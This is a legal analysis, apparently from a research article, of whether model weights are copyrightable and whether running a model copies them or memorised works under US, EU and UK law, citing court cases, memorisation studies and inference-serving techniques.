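An operator would say that weights are also data that a program reads from memory while it runs. They are not commands, and the software that uses them can load a different model. Nobody can reproduce that software from the weights. The operator could add that weights determine what the model can do, and that the Court of Justice has refused to protect functionality.

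The developer can point out that weights differ from the variables in Datel. Those variables came into existence during play and changed with the player's actions, whereas a developer supplies the weights in advance and they stay the same however many people use the model. The KV cache, which changes with every request, is a much closer match for the variables. The Court's qualification may also help the developer, because if the relevant program is the whole model, copying the weights provides nearly everything needed to recreate it.

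That last argument depends on whether "the program" includes the weights or is only the code that runs the model. The weights plainly help someone to reproduce the program in the first case, but not in the second. *Sony v Datel* does not settle which definition is right, because the variables in that case could not have been used to reproduce the game under either one.

These differences distinguish weights from runtime variables, but they don't show that weights are program expression. A game's artwork also comes with the game and stays the same while it runs, but it is protected because an artist drew it, not because the program uses it. Weights have no such artist, and they fit the tests in *Werbeblocker IV* badly. Billions of numbers in a grid are not obviously a sequence of commands, and it is doubtful that they reflect anyone's intellectual creation. Bytecode is a stronger candidate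 because, like object code, it derives from text that a programmer wrote.

If a court held that weights are not protected, their developer would have to rely on contract, trade secret or unfair competition law. A court might prefer to leave the question open. The Bundesgerichtshof confirmed that judges may assume protection and dismiss a claim for lack of infringement, but it held that they can generally do so only if they have clearly identified the protected object and the features that justify its protection. A German court could not easily assume that weights are protected in some unspecified way and then excuse the copy in memory, because the available exception depends on whether the weights are a program or another kind of work.

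## The view that weights carry copies of other people's works

If weights encode a novel closely enough to count as a copy of it, an operator who loads the model also loads that copy into accelerator memory, whether or not copyright protects the weights. A server that reloads the model every night would reproduce the novel each time, even if no customer ever asked about it.

In May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted the core of this argument in the training part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. In its view, weights can infringe if the model has retained substantial protected expression from a work. Copying those weights later may also infringe, even if the person copying them had no part in the training. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office had no case to cite for treating whatever the weights contain as a fixed copy. The Office's reasoning also leaves open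 the harder question of whether the weights contain a particular work, since a file can be stable without containing that work.

### What researchers extracted from Llama 3.1 70B

The best evidence that some weights contain a novel comes from experiments by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses its weights to assign a probability to every possible next token. Most services then pick a token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

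The researchers removed the randomness by using beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once and looks for the most probable sequence overall. They gave the model a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it produced a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The output matched the reference text by 99.2 per cent. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "mom" for "mum", because the researchers compared the output with the British edition. Running the same code again gives the same book. The model also generated hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word when prompted with only the novel's first sentence.

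They also measured how likely the model was to reproduce the original text. Given 50 tokens from anywhere in either book, it had a more than 95 per cent chance of producing exactly the next 50. For books that could not have been in its training data, such as sequels published after it was trained, the probability of producing the real text was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A model that had learned only an author's style would be far less likely to reproduce the text of *Harry Potter*.

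The same method failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained on that book too. The model wrote a different story in a similar voice. It named the hero, James Stark, who was not in the prompt, so training had left some trace of the book but apparently not its text. Two earlier Meta models of similar size had memorised much less of *Harry Potter* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* than this one. A list of training data is therefore not enough to determine which books a model contains. A failed extraction does not prove that a book is absent, because newer methods keep finding text that older ones missed.

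### A test based on ease of extraction

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Llama 3.1 70B easily meets this test for *Harry Potter*, and they think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of the book, or at least near-perfect blueprints for making one. The model doesn't meet the test for *Sandman Slim*, at least with current methods. Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases, including Meta, so the finding about *Harry Potter* goes against the interests of a former client.

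Works that emerge only after hundreds or thousands of attempts are harder to classify. If 999 out of 1,000 answers contain new text, it seems odd to say that the model stored the thousandth in advance but generated the others when prompted. Lemley and Cooper conclude that such a model probably holds the ingredients of the work rather than a copy of it. They acknowledge that the memorised passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each alternative has a probability of one in 100 million. In that case, beam search may find the passage on its first attempt. The effort needed to extract a work therefore depends partly on the method, and a court would have to decide whether to consider what an ordinary user would do or what a specialist could do.

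Under this test, a file's legal status also depends on the progress of research. A better extraction method published next year could turn a file that seemed harmless into evidence of infringement, even if its weights hadn't changed. Lemley and Cooper accept this result, though they call it unsatisfying as policy. They would prefer a rule based only on a model's outputs, but they think this would require Congress to change the Act or courts to stretch it.

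This approach is easier to defend than treating every trace of a work as a copy or holding that weights can never contain one. Under the first rule, a model might infringe millions of works that nobody could ever read from it. The second would let a publisher distribute a novel freely by training a model to recite it. The statutory definition of a copy leaves room for this approach because it allows for the aid of a machine without specifying how much work the machine may need to do.

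### The objection that extraction proves too little

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* disputes the inference that a model contains a copy of a work because the work can be extracted from it. Haviv and colleagues accept that trained weights carry information about the training data, but argue that this is not enough to make them copies, because courts dealing with earlier technologies looked at whether people could retrieve the work. A PDF counts as a copy because standard software can open it. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody has contains the same information, but is arguably not a copy.

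On this view, extraction is a noisy procedure that relies on prior knowledge supplied by the person carrying it out, unlike opening a PDF. For example, Cooper and colleagues got passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model by prompting it with other passages from the book. Haviv and colleagues compare this to reconstructing a picture from a scan of the brain of someone looking at it. The scan contains information about the picture, but the software fills in gaps using what it learned from many other images, and nobody would conclude that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

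Lemley and Cooper answer that the brain-scan analogy fails because a scan needs a separate system to produce the image, whereas the model being tested generates the text itself. A prompt affects whether the memorised text comes out, but it does not put the text in the model. They add that careful studies rule out the prompt as the source of the text, which is the purpose of the comparison with unseen sequels.

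This reply seems decisive for *Harry Potter*, since a prompt of a sentence or so cannot supply 304 pages. The objection is stronger when the prompt is long and the recovered passage is short. It is also strong for weakly memorised books because, as with the encrypted PDF, the information exists but nobody can practically extract it. The functional test already excludes most of those books, so the two sides disagree less about outcomes than their language suggests.

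Haviv and colleagues also cite legal scholars who think copyright should cover only uses that communicate a work's expression to people. Weights communicate nothing until somebody prompts the model. Lemley and Cooper sympathise with the scholars' view as policy but doubt that it is US law, because courts have rejected a communication requirement. An object also meets the definition of a copy if the work can be "reproduced" from it, whether or not anyone perceives the work.

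### The two Munich judgments

The Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht, or LG, München I) in Germany has twice found copies inside a model. GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, brought both cases.

The first judgment, *GEMA v. OpenAI* of 11 November 2025, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which OpenAI's models had reproduced in reply to simple requests. The court inferred that the lyrics were in the models, because the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The models held the lyrics only as probabilities spread over many parameters, but the court considered this enough because people could make the lyrics perceptible with technical help.

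OpenAI relied on an EU exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has opted out. The court held that the exception did not cover copies that remain in the finished model, and refused to extend it by analogy. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court reasoned that the exception is based on the assumption that mining only extracts information and so does not threaten authors' income, whereas a copy in the model does threaten it. The court added that the risk of memorisation comes entirely from the developer's side, and that extending the exception would make authors bear that risk without payment.

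The exception for temporary copies did not protect OpenAI either. A lyric in a stored model stays there for as long as the file exists, and no automatic process removes it, so the copy can hardly be temporary. This reasoning applies only to the stored model, so it leaves open whether the exception could cover a second copy of the lyric that exists only while the model is loaded.

LG München I (2026) returned to the question on 31 July in *GEMA v. Suno*, about a service that generates songs. Its order treats the model as containing copies. It prohibits copying six musical works in the United States for training, copying them in Germany "by storage in the form of parameters or other data structures" in the model, and several acts connected with offering the service and its output. The order labels the second of these "reproduction in the model" and refers to what had already happened in versions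 3.5 and 4 of Suno. The court's reasons also describe the works as memorised in the models.

GEMA's evidence was less direct than a model reciting a book. Its staff and lawyers entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but nothing about the melody. Suno's models produced recordings with melodies strikingly similar to the originals. In the output for "Big in Japan", every note of the verse had an exact counterpart in the original. The verse melody of "Forever Young" differed by one passing note, which the court thought listeners would hardly notice.

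Suno replied that the lyrics dictated the rhythm and much of the melodic contour, and that GEMA had needed 338 prompts. It also argued that its parameters could not store even one per cent of the training data, so nobody could explain why they would contain these six songs in particular. GEMA answered that lyrics determine little more than which syllables are stressed, that the other prompts had also produced infringing songs, and that it had submitted the clearest examples.

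The argument about storage space is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has to show that a model contains everything it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper note that text is more likely to be memorised if it appears repeatedly in the training data, and a collection of millions of recordings could easily include several of the same famous hit. The number of prompts is a better point, but it varied greatly by song. GEMA entered 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" but only four for "Mambo No. 5". Four prompts would probably count as little effort under the functional test. However, the Munich court did not apply that test, and it accepted outputs that were recognisable versions of the songs rather than near-exact copies.

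Suno invoked the exception for temporary copies for its outputs, not for the model. It argued that a new song stays on a German server for only a few minutes and in the working memory of the listener's device while it plays. GEMA replied that these copies have independent economic significance because they let people listen immediately, which makes the service more useful. The order forbids Suno to reproduce the outputs, so this defence failed.

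Neither judgment is final. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that *GEMA v. OpenAI* is under appeal, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) says the case is pending before the Munich Court of Appeals. The same court decided both cases, so the second adds detail but does not independently confirm the first.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

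A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached the opposite result about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. During the trial, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. It kept its claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies that someone else made.

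Under section 27(3) of the 1988 Act, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights met this definition when users downloaded them in Britain, because making the weights had involved copying its photographs, whether or not the weights contained any of them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so the definition could in principle cover a downloaded model. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that the weights had never stored Getty's photographs.

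Getty relied on *Sony v. Ball*, in which a memory chip became an infringing article for the brief time it held a copy of a game. The judge distinguished the case because the weights had never contained a copy. Her reasoning leaves *Ball* intact. If a British operator loads a model that does store a novel, the two cases together suggest that the processor's memory becomes an infringing copy until the operator unloads the model.

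The English court relied on evidence that weights do not directly store the pixel values of training images, and that a single image changes them very little. The first point does not show that weights contain no copies, because a JPEG file does not store pixel values directly either, and it is plainly a copy of the picture. The second is true of a typical image, but it does not rule out memorisation of an unusual or frequently repeated one, and researchers had already extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion in 2023. The ruling is best understood as a finding about Getty's photographs on the evidence before the court. Lemley and Cooper likewise stress that the English court considered a different model, medium and body of evidence from the Munich court.

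The English and German courts disagree about how to describe training. The High Court saw the weights as the product of patterns learned from the works, while the Munich court saw them as another form in which a work can exist. But if an English judge had evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had output *Harry Potter*, the judge might well find under the High Court's legal test that the weights stored the book.

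The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December. The decision will not settle every UK question about AI and copyright (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty won on its main argument, a model could be an infringing copy because of how it was made, even if nobody could extract a work from it. That would put someone who imports an open model in a much worse position than the Munich judgments do.

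### The Advocate General in Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice has a case about generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*. A Hungarian news publisher sued over answers from Google's chatbot that drew on the publisher's articles. The Hungarian court asked the EU court whether training such a model reproduces the articles, and whether the provider is responsible when an answer contains protected text.

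In 2026 Advocate General Szpunar advised that Google could be liable for infringing answers, and Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* takes this as a signal that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles. He also advised that the temporary-copy exception depends on the circumstances of each copy. That gives little support to a general rule that copies made inside a computer are lawful, but it also does not support the claim that every loaded model infringes.

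His opinion bears much more directly on what a chatbot displays than on what its weights contain. A company that runs a downloaded model for the public also provides the model's answers, so it could be liable for them whatever the Court decides about weights.

### Downloading and running an open-weight model

In the United States, someone who downloads a model that contains a copy of a book can be liable even if he collected no books and trained nothing, because on Lemley and Cooper's analysis the download itself reproduces the book. The book's author would not have to show that the downloader knew about the book. Lemley and Cooper think a strict reading of the law exposes open models to more liability than closed ones merely because more people make copies of them, though they think this result makes little sense.

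He could hardly find out anyway. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of graphics-processor time to test only about 0.1 per cent of the books in Books3, a collection of around 200,000 pirated e-books that Meta used to train its Llama models. If a court found a copy, he might have to give up the whole model, since Lemley and Cooper describe deleting particular information from a trained model as very difficult and perhaps impossible.

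A defendant in the United States could raise two main defences, one of which is that a copy nobody can practically access is too trivial to infringe. Lemley and Cooper think this is a logical extension of existing law, though no court has adopted it for a model. The argument is stronger for a company like OpenAI, whose service can filter what users see, than for someone who holds the weights themselves and can choose the prompts and decoding method.

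Fair use is a more promising defense. Two federal judges in California held in 2025 that training language models was fair use, and similar reasoning could protect a latent copy that only helps a model write new text. The argument is weaker for a company that sells access to the model, and weaker still if customers receive the book.

A novelist who can sue over the download of a model rarely needs to rely on the copy in accelerator memory, but that copy could help her if the download happened long ago. US law gives her three years to sue, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014) that each new infringement starts its own three-year period. If loading a model makes a copy, an operator who downloaded it four years ago and loaded it again last week has infringed within the past three years.

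In Germany, a downloader would face the Munich court's view that storing a model with memorised lyrics reproduces those lyrics. The text-and-data-mining exception would probably not help, for the same reason it did not help OpenAI. An individual might invoke the private copying exception, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *ACI Adam* (2014) that the exception does not cover copies made from an unlawful source.

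The temporary-copy exception cannot cover the file on the disk, but it might cover the copy in memory if the operator has a lawful use for it. *GEMA v. Suno* makes a lawful use harder to show for anyone serving a model to the public. LG München I held that Suno communicated the songs to the public simply by offering the model and the service, because users could call up the songs, whether or not anyone did. If that is right, loading a model to offer it publicly enables a use that copyright restricts. A person who runs the same model privately communicates nothing to the public and has a better claim to lawful use, though the unlicensed source of the lyrics would still weaken that claim.

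In the UK, a downloader is safer while the High Court's ruling stands, at least for models that resemble Stable Diffusion. If a claimant could prove that the weights store her work, she could sue over the download itself, since storing a work electronically is a form of copying. To claim secondary infringement, she would also have to show that the operator knew, or had reason to believe, that the model was an infringing copy. A letter from her with a convincing demonstration might be enough to give the operator reason to believe this.

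### Models on servers in other countries

A company can avoid some of these claims by choosing where it makes its copies. Stability AI benefited from this when Getty had to abandon its claim about training.

The copy made for serving can be harder to keep out of a country. Suno is an American company that hosts its website in the United States, but it used an outside provider with edge servers, which are placed close to users to reduce delay. For German customers, the model was stored on servers in Germany. GEMA argued that Suno had accepted this risk even if it had not chosen the region. LG München I held Suno responsible for reproducing the songs there. The court referred only to storage and did not specify whether the model was on a disk, in accelerator memory or both. An operator can therefore become subject to the law of a country it did not choose if its cloud provider automatically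 moves the model closer to users.

A company that kept every server outside Germany would make no reproduction there, but it might still face a claim for infringing the right of communication to the public. The Munich court relied partly on the servers in Germany when it found that Suno had infringed that right, so it is unclear how the court would treat a service that has German customers but runs only on servers abroad.

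Using a foreign server may not keep the case out of a German court either. The Munich court accepted jurisdiction over Suno's training in the United States and applied US law to it. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports that the court found no fair use, contrary to the two Californian judges. The court based its jurisdiction on a statute that lets collecting societies bring all their claims against one infringer in a single court. A novelist suing alone could not use that rule, but a collecting society with a valid claim over acts in Germany could try to add a claim for each time the same company loaded the model in Virginia. A Munich judge would then have to decide whether data in American accelerator memory is "fixed".

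## How long, and in what form, weights stay in memory

Whether weights in accelerator memory are fixed depends partly on how the operator runs the model. Some operators keep the same weights loaded for weeks, and others overwrite each piece within a tenth of a second. Under the strict reading of *MAI*, both are copies, while under *Cartoon Network* only the lasting ones are. EU and UK law covers even fleeting reproductions but exempts some of them.

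To illustrate the differences, suppose a model has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 GB in total.

### Models that stay loaded

An Austrian computing cluster for humanities researchers keeps a set of open models loaded all the time. Each of the largest takes up an entire machine with eight graphics processors, according to *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026). *gKSM* (2026) reports that weights stay in memory even when a model receives very few requests, because operators want to avoid slow restarts.

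Weights that stay in memory for a day are copies under either US approach, since Ellis found minutes sufficient and Walker accepted his reasoning. Perzanowski would ask how long the medium typically holds a work, and hardware research suggests that this depends on the kind of data. Jackson (2026), in *Memory as a Temporal Resource*, sorts a model server's data by how long it has to stay correct, and puts the weights in the longest-lasting class. *Heterogeneous Memory Design Exploration for AI Accelerators* (2026) contrasts weights, which need storage for hours, with intermediate results, which need it for microseconds. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) proposes separate long-term and short-term memory for the two kinds of data. Asking how long memory holds data in general would therefore not help a court, but memory typically holds weights for a long time.

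Like other dynamic memory, accelerator memory needs constant refreshing. *GPUHammer* (2025) explains that a graphics processor refreshes each row of its memory at least once every 16 or 32 milliseconds. An operator might therefore argue that no electrical charge lasts a tenth of a second, and that the weights are stored more briefly than Cablevision's television programmes were.

This argument is weak. A refresh puts the same value back, whereas Cablevision's buffers replaced each piece of a programme with the next. Walker also noted that those buffers were a form of RAM, so he can't have been distinguishing them from the memory in *MAI* by type. If each refresh ended one copy and began another, a server refreshing every 32 milliseconds would make about 2.7 million copies of the model a day. Jackson points out that SRAM, the type used for small on-chip caches, keeps its contents without refreshing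 while the power is on. The argument would therefore make weights in those caches more likely to count as copies than weights in the main accelerator memory, which holds them for far longer.

Future hardware may make volatility irrelevant. *HBFresh* (Zhu and Sun, 2026) studies high-bandwidth flash, an emerging type of memory that sits next to the processor and holds weights the operator writes once and reads many times. Flash keeps its contents when the power goes off, so a model stored there would be about as durable as a file on a disk.

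### Models that operators swap in and out

An operator with many rarely used models often cannot keep them all loaded. *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) gives an example with 27 models whose weights total 620 GB, on a system with room for only 80 GB in each group of processors, so the system has to keep removing some models to load others. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes services that start a model only when requests arrive and stop it when the requests end.

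When the software starts with nothing loaded, it loads the weights and then makes other preparations, such as deciding how much memory to leave for requests. The weights have therefore probably been in memory for several seconds by the time the first answer appears.

Swapping models can be much faster if the software is already running. Hu (2026) calculates in *JointServe* that a 15.2 GB model needs at least 0.63 seconds to move from host memory to the processor, compared with 67.76 seconds for a full reload from disk. If the model then gives one short answer and another model overwrites it, its weights may have been in the processor's memory for only two or three seconds. *Cartoon Network* left open whether that is long enough to count as a copy.

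But fast swapping usually depends on a longer-lasting copy elsewhere. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a "sleep" mode that frees the accelerator memory but keeps a copy of the weights in host memory, so that waking the model only requires copying them back. For GLM-5.2, a large model, this copy takes up 373 GB. The weights might be in accelerator memory for three seconds and in host memory all week, and the developer could sue over the copy in host memory. Yuan and colleagues caution that host memory is not always large enough for this. An operator without enough host memory would have to reload the weights from storage, where they are normally kept in a file on disk.

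The disk that holds the weights may not be in the machine that runs the model. The Austrian cluster loads its models over a fast network from central storage, because loading 140 GB this way takes about 5 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds from a machine's own drives. The machine that runs the model then has no durable copy, although the cluster has one in central storage. If a different company ran the storage, the operator might have the weights only in memory.

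Stopping a model does not always remove its weights from memory. *Tangram* (2025) proposes leaving all or part of an inactive model in accelerator memory so that it starts faster next time. The statutory test depends on how long the work stays embodied, so the relevant period would run until something overwrites the weights or the power goes off, even if no one is using the model. A log showing when the operator served requests would understate that period.

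The KV cache holds results computed from the text in progress, not weights, and operators often keep it after removing the model. In Hu's measurements, restoring the cache of a typical long programming session from host memory took 0.05 seconds, while recomputing it took 2.64 seconds. *Talaria* (2026) explains that a system has to track which model each block of the cache belongs to and whether the block is still valid. Keeping a block doesn't keep any copy of the weights in memory longer, and nobody can run the model from it.

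In the *ModelLess* set-up, weight backups and the host's KV cache together occupy about 1.5 TB on one machine, so a developer could not tell from total memory use how much memory the weights take up.

### One model across several processors

If the operator splits the 140 GB model evenly over eight processors, each holds only 17.5 GB. The operator might argue that the work is therefore not fixed in any single material object. A court would probably reject this argument if the processors are in one machine and work together on every request. It could treat the machine as the object, or the eight memories as a set, like a novel printed in eight volumes.

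Treating each processor separately would not help the operator much. Copying a substantial part of a work can infringe, and an eighth of a protected set of weights would probably be substantial. EU law protects part of a work if that part contains the author's own intellectual creation. This is difficult to show for weights, but hardly more difficult for an eighth of them than for the full set.

The split matters more to a novelist whose book the model has memorised. Serving software commonly divides every layer among the processors, so no single processor can produce any text alone. The novelist would need the court to consider all eight processors together. That seems right under the functional test, because the processors produce the text together.

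Pieces of a model can also move within a system. *OServe* (2026) transfers weights directly between processors when demand changes, because reloading the model takes minutes. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a pool of shared memory from which several processors can load the same model. This cut the start-up time for eight instances from about 2,560 seconds to about 320. A piece may stay on one processor only briefly while the complete model stays somewhere in the system for days. How long the copy lasted would then depend on whether the court looked at one processor or the whole system. The whole system seems the better choice when one operator controls it.

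The operator's argument is stronger when different people own the processors. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which each participant runs one part of a model and nobody ever has all of it. The system regularly applies random, reversible changes where one participant's part connects to the next. The model as a whole behaves the same, but a part saved at one time won't work with a part saved at another. Making these changes every 30 seconds adds 3 per cent to the response time.

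At any moment, the participants together have a complete working model, so a developer could argue that they jointly made a copy, though it could point only to a part in a claim against one participant. Some of the numbers may last only 30 seconds before the system changes them. But the new numbers encode the same model, so a court could reasonably treat the copy as continuing, as it presumably would if someone kept re-encrypting a file.

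### Streaming a model layer by layer

*ChunkFlow* (2026) describes the standard way to stream a model that is too large for the processor's memory, in this case a diffusion model. The software first loads every layer into host memory. While the processor works on one layer, the software copies the next one into the processor's memory, which never holds more than two layers because the software releases each layer once the processor has finished with it.

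If the 140 GB model has 80 equal layers, each is 1.75 GB. Over a link that carries 50 GB a second, one layer takes 0.035 seconds to arrive and the whole model takes 2.8 seconds. These figures are realistic. Sugiura, Tokusashi and Matsutani (2026), in *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs*, measured about 0.028 seconds per layer for a model with 30 billion weights and 0.047 seconds for one with 66 billion. Transfers took nearly three times as long when the software had not reserved a fixed area of host memory for them.

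Walker asked how long each *bit* of data stayed, so the relevant time is how long each layer stays, even though the whole model takes more than twice Cablevision's 1.2 seconds to pass through. Each layer takes 0.035 seconds to load and is removed soon after the next one has loaded, so no part of it needs to stay much longer than 0.07 seconds. The smaller of Cablevision's buffers held its data for longer, a tenth of a second. On Walker's reasoning, the streamed layers are probably not fixed in accelerator memory.

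Each layer is loaded again for every token, because a language model needs all its layers to produce one. A 500-token answer would send the whole model through the processor 500 times and take about 23 minutes, and each layer would spend around 35 seconds there in total. But the statute requires an embodiment to be sufficiently permanent or stable, and adding up 500 separate periods does not make any of them more stable.

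The repeated loading is much better evidence of a stable copy outside the processor. The processor must reload every layer for each new token, so some device must hold the complete model for as long as the processor is answering. In both *ChunkFlow* and the work by Sugiura and colleagues, that device is host memory. Cablevision's buffers did not need a complete stored copy behind them, because the programmes arrived live from the television channels. An operator streaming the example model may have only 3.5 GB on the processor at once, but all 140 GB stay in host memory throughout, and the developer can sue over that copy.

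Streaming everything is also slow, so operators have good reason to keep part of the model in place. Sugiura and colleagues found that transfers took about 98 per cent of the time spent generating text with the usual method. Their alternative keeps some layers on the graphics processor, streams others, and has the computer's main processor run the rest directly from host memory. Hu's system kept 23 layers of a 70-billion-weight model permanently on the graphics processor and streamed the remainder. Those 23 layers took up 42 GB, nearly a third of the model.

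*MorphServe* (2025) similarly relies on host memory. It replaces a layer with a more compressed version in about 6 milliseconds, and can safely discard the original from the graphics processor because host memory holds every version of every layer.

An operator could avoid keeping its own lasting copy by fetching each layer over a network from someone else's storage. At the speed reported for the Austrian cluster, moving the 140 GB needed for each token would take about 5 seconds. This might be tolerable for an occasional overnight job, but few customers would wait 40 minutes for a 500-token answer.

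### On-chip caches and the problem of fragments

Weights must then move from accelerator memory to small memories on the chip itself before the processor can calculate with them (*DAK*, 2026). *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) measured the effective capacity of each half of the L2 cache, the larger of these memories, at 30 MB on Nvidia's H200 processor and 62 MB on the newer B200. The smallest caches belong to individual processing blocks, and *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) gives their size as at most 256 KB on one chip and 128 KB on another. A 256 KB cache can hold roughly 130,000 weights, about two millionths of the example model.

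Jackson notes that a small block of numbers in a matrix calculation may be useless after hundreds or thousands of processor cycles, or around a microsecond. If such blocks are large enough to matter, they are copies under the Copyright Office's 2001 test, because they last long enough for the processor to read them. Under *Cartoon Network*, they clearly exist too briefly to be copies.

The amount of data held in memory at once is a separate problem, which the judges in *Cartoon Network* did not fully resolve. Cablevision argued that its buffers held too little data to matter. The trial judge disagreed because the buffers' "aggregate effect" was to reproduce all the programming. On appeal, Judge Walker left this point open, but he considered the fragments together when deciding whether the work was embodied in the buffers, and separately when deciding whether it stayed there long enough. On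 his approach, streaming a whole model through a cache would therefore embody the model there without fixing it.

EU law, by contrast, considers only the fragments in memory at a given moment, not all those that pass through it. The leading authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* in *FAPL v QC Leisure*, a case about football broadcasts and satellite decoders. Under that judgment, fragments that exist at the same time are a partial reproduction if together they contain the author's own intellectual creation, even if the decoder erases them immediately.

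For a streamed model, the processor holds two of the 80 layers at a time, or 2.5 per cent of the weights. A developer with a valid copyright in the weights could argue that these 3.5 GB are a protected part of its work. A novelist would find it harder to argue that they contain a protected part of her novel, because nobody can extract her text from two layers alone. Both could avoid this difficulty by pointing to host memory, which holds all the layers at once.

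An operator could also make a good argument that the temporary-copy exception covers streamed layers. In *FAPL*, nobody disputed that the fragments in the decoder were temporary and transient and formed part of a technological process. The Court added that they were an inseparable part of receiving the broadcast, and that viewers had no influence over them and might not even know about them. The comparison is inexact because an operator chooses to stream a model, but customers are equally unaware of which layer is on the processor. The use would still have to be lawful, and the exception would be harder to apply to the full set of weights in host memory, which stays there until someone stops the service.

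### Encrypted weights

Encryption may leave the operator unable to read the weights in its own machine, but the US definition of a copy doesn't explicitly require the person who has the object to be able to perceive or reproduce the work from it. Encrypting a model file on disk makes little difference to the copy in memory, because the software normally decrypts the weights before using them.

Confidential computing uses special hardware to hide the weights from the company that runs the machine. Researchers disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in accelerator memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) states that they are, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Nvidia added this protection with its B100 processor, after leaving the memory of the earlier H100 unprotected. Jain and colleagues say that the hardware of both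 generations only restricts who can read the memory and leaves the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them on every pass would be too slow.

The legal result should be the same in either case. The processor obtains usable weights from the memory every time it runs the model, so a machine can read the work even if the host's staff cannot. A manuscript in a locked safe is still a copy, even if the bank that owns the safe has no key. The same applies to Jain and colleagues' defence. It scatters the weights around the memory so that a raw dump makes no sense, but the authorised software still reads them in the right order.

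Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is a harder case. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes arrangements in which the server has the model only in encrypted form, so no part of the machine can recover the weights. But the operator could send the encrypted numbers to whoever has the key, who could decrypt them. Haviv and colleagues thought an encrypted PDF was arguably not a copy if nobody had the key. Here somebody does, so a US court would probably find a copy if the numbers stay in memory long enough. The EU's wording covers reproduction "in any form", which makes a copy even easier to find.

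The question is mostly theoretical for now. According to *LLM-Redactor* (2026), running a full language model this way is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal. An answer that usually takes one second would take about 3 to 28 hours.

### Likely results for each set-up

In the table, "precedent" means courts have decided the point for ordinary programs on similar facts, "statute" means the legislation expressly covers temporary reproductions, and "inference" means the conclusion goes further than either. The table assumes that the weights are a protected work and, for EU and UK law, that they are not a computer program.

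| Set-up | Strict reading of *MAI* | *Cartoon Network* | EU and UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model loaded for hours or days | Copy (precedent) | Copy (precedent) | Reproduction (statute); exception doubtful (inference) |
| Whole model swapped in for a few seconds | Copy (inference) | Unclear (inference) | Reproduction (statute); exception likely if removal is automatic and the use lawful (inference) |
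| Model split over eight processors in one machine for hours | Copy (inference) | Copy (inference) | Reproduction; exception doubtful (inference) |
| Model split among separate owners for hours | Each has a copy of a part; joint copy arguable (inference) | Same (inference) | Each reproduces a part if it contains the author's creation; exception doubtful (inference) |
| Streamed layers in accelerator memory | Copy (inference) | Probably not a copy (inference) | Probably partial reproduction; exception likely if the use is lawful (inference) |
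| Full set in host memory during streaming or sleep | Copy (precedent) | Copy if it stays for minutes or longer (precedent) | Reproduction (statute); exception doubtful (inference) |
| Fragments in on-chip caches | Copy unless too small (inference) | Not a copy (inference) | Often too small; otherwise exception likely if the use is lawful (inference) |
| KV cache alone | No copy of the weights (inference) | No copy of the weights (inference) | No reproduction of the weights (inference) |
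| Confidential computing, model loaded for hours | Copy (inference) | Copy (inference) | Reproduction; exception doubtful (inference) |
| Homomorphic encryption, model loaded for hours | Probably a copy (inference) | Probably a copy (inference) | Probably reproduction; exception doubtful (inference) |

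## What the answer means for enforcing model licences

Running a model usually keeps the weights in some part of the machine long enough to count as a copy under US law. Copyright gives the owner exclusive rights over copying a work but not over running it, so that copy is often the developer's only basis for suing a user who breaks a licence. The developer must still connect the copy to the licence term the user broke, and the weights must be protected by copyright.

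### Conditions and covenants

US courts sort the terms of a copyright licence into conditions and covenants. A condition limits the permission, so a user who breaks it is copying without permission, which is infringement. A covenant is a promise, and if the user breaks it, the owner can normally sue only for breach of contract.

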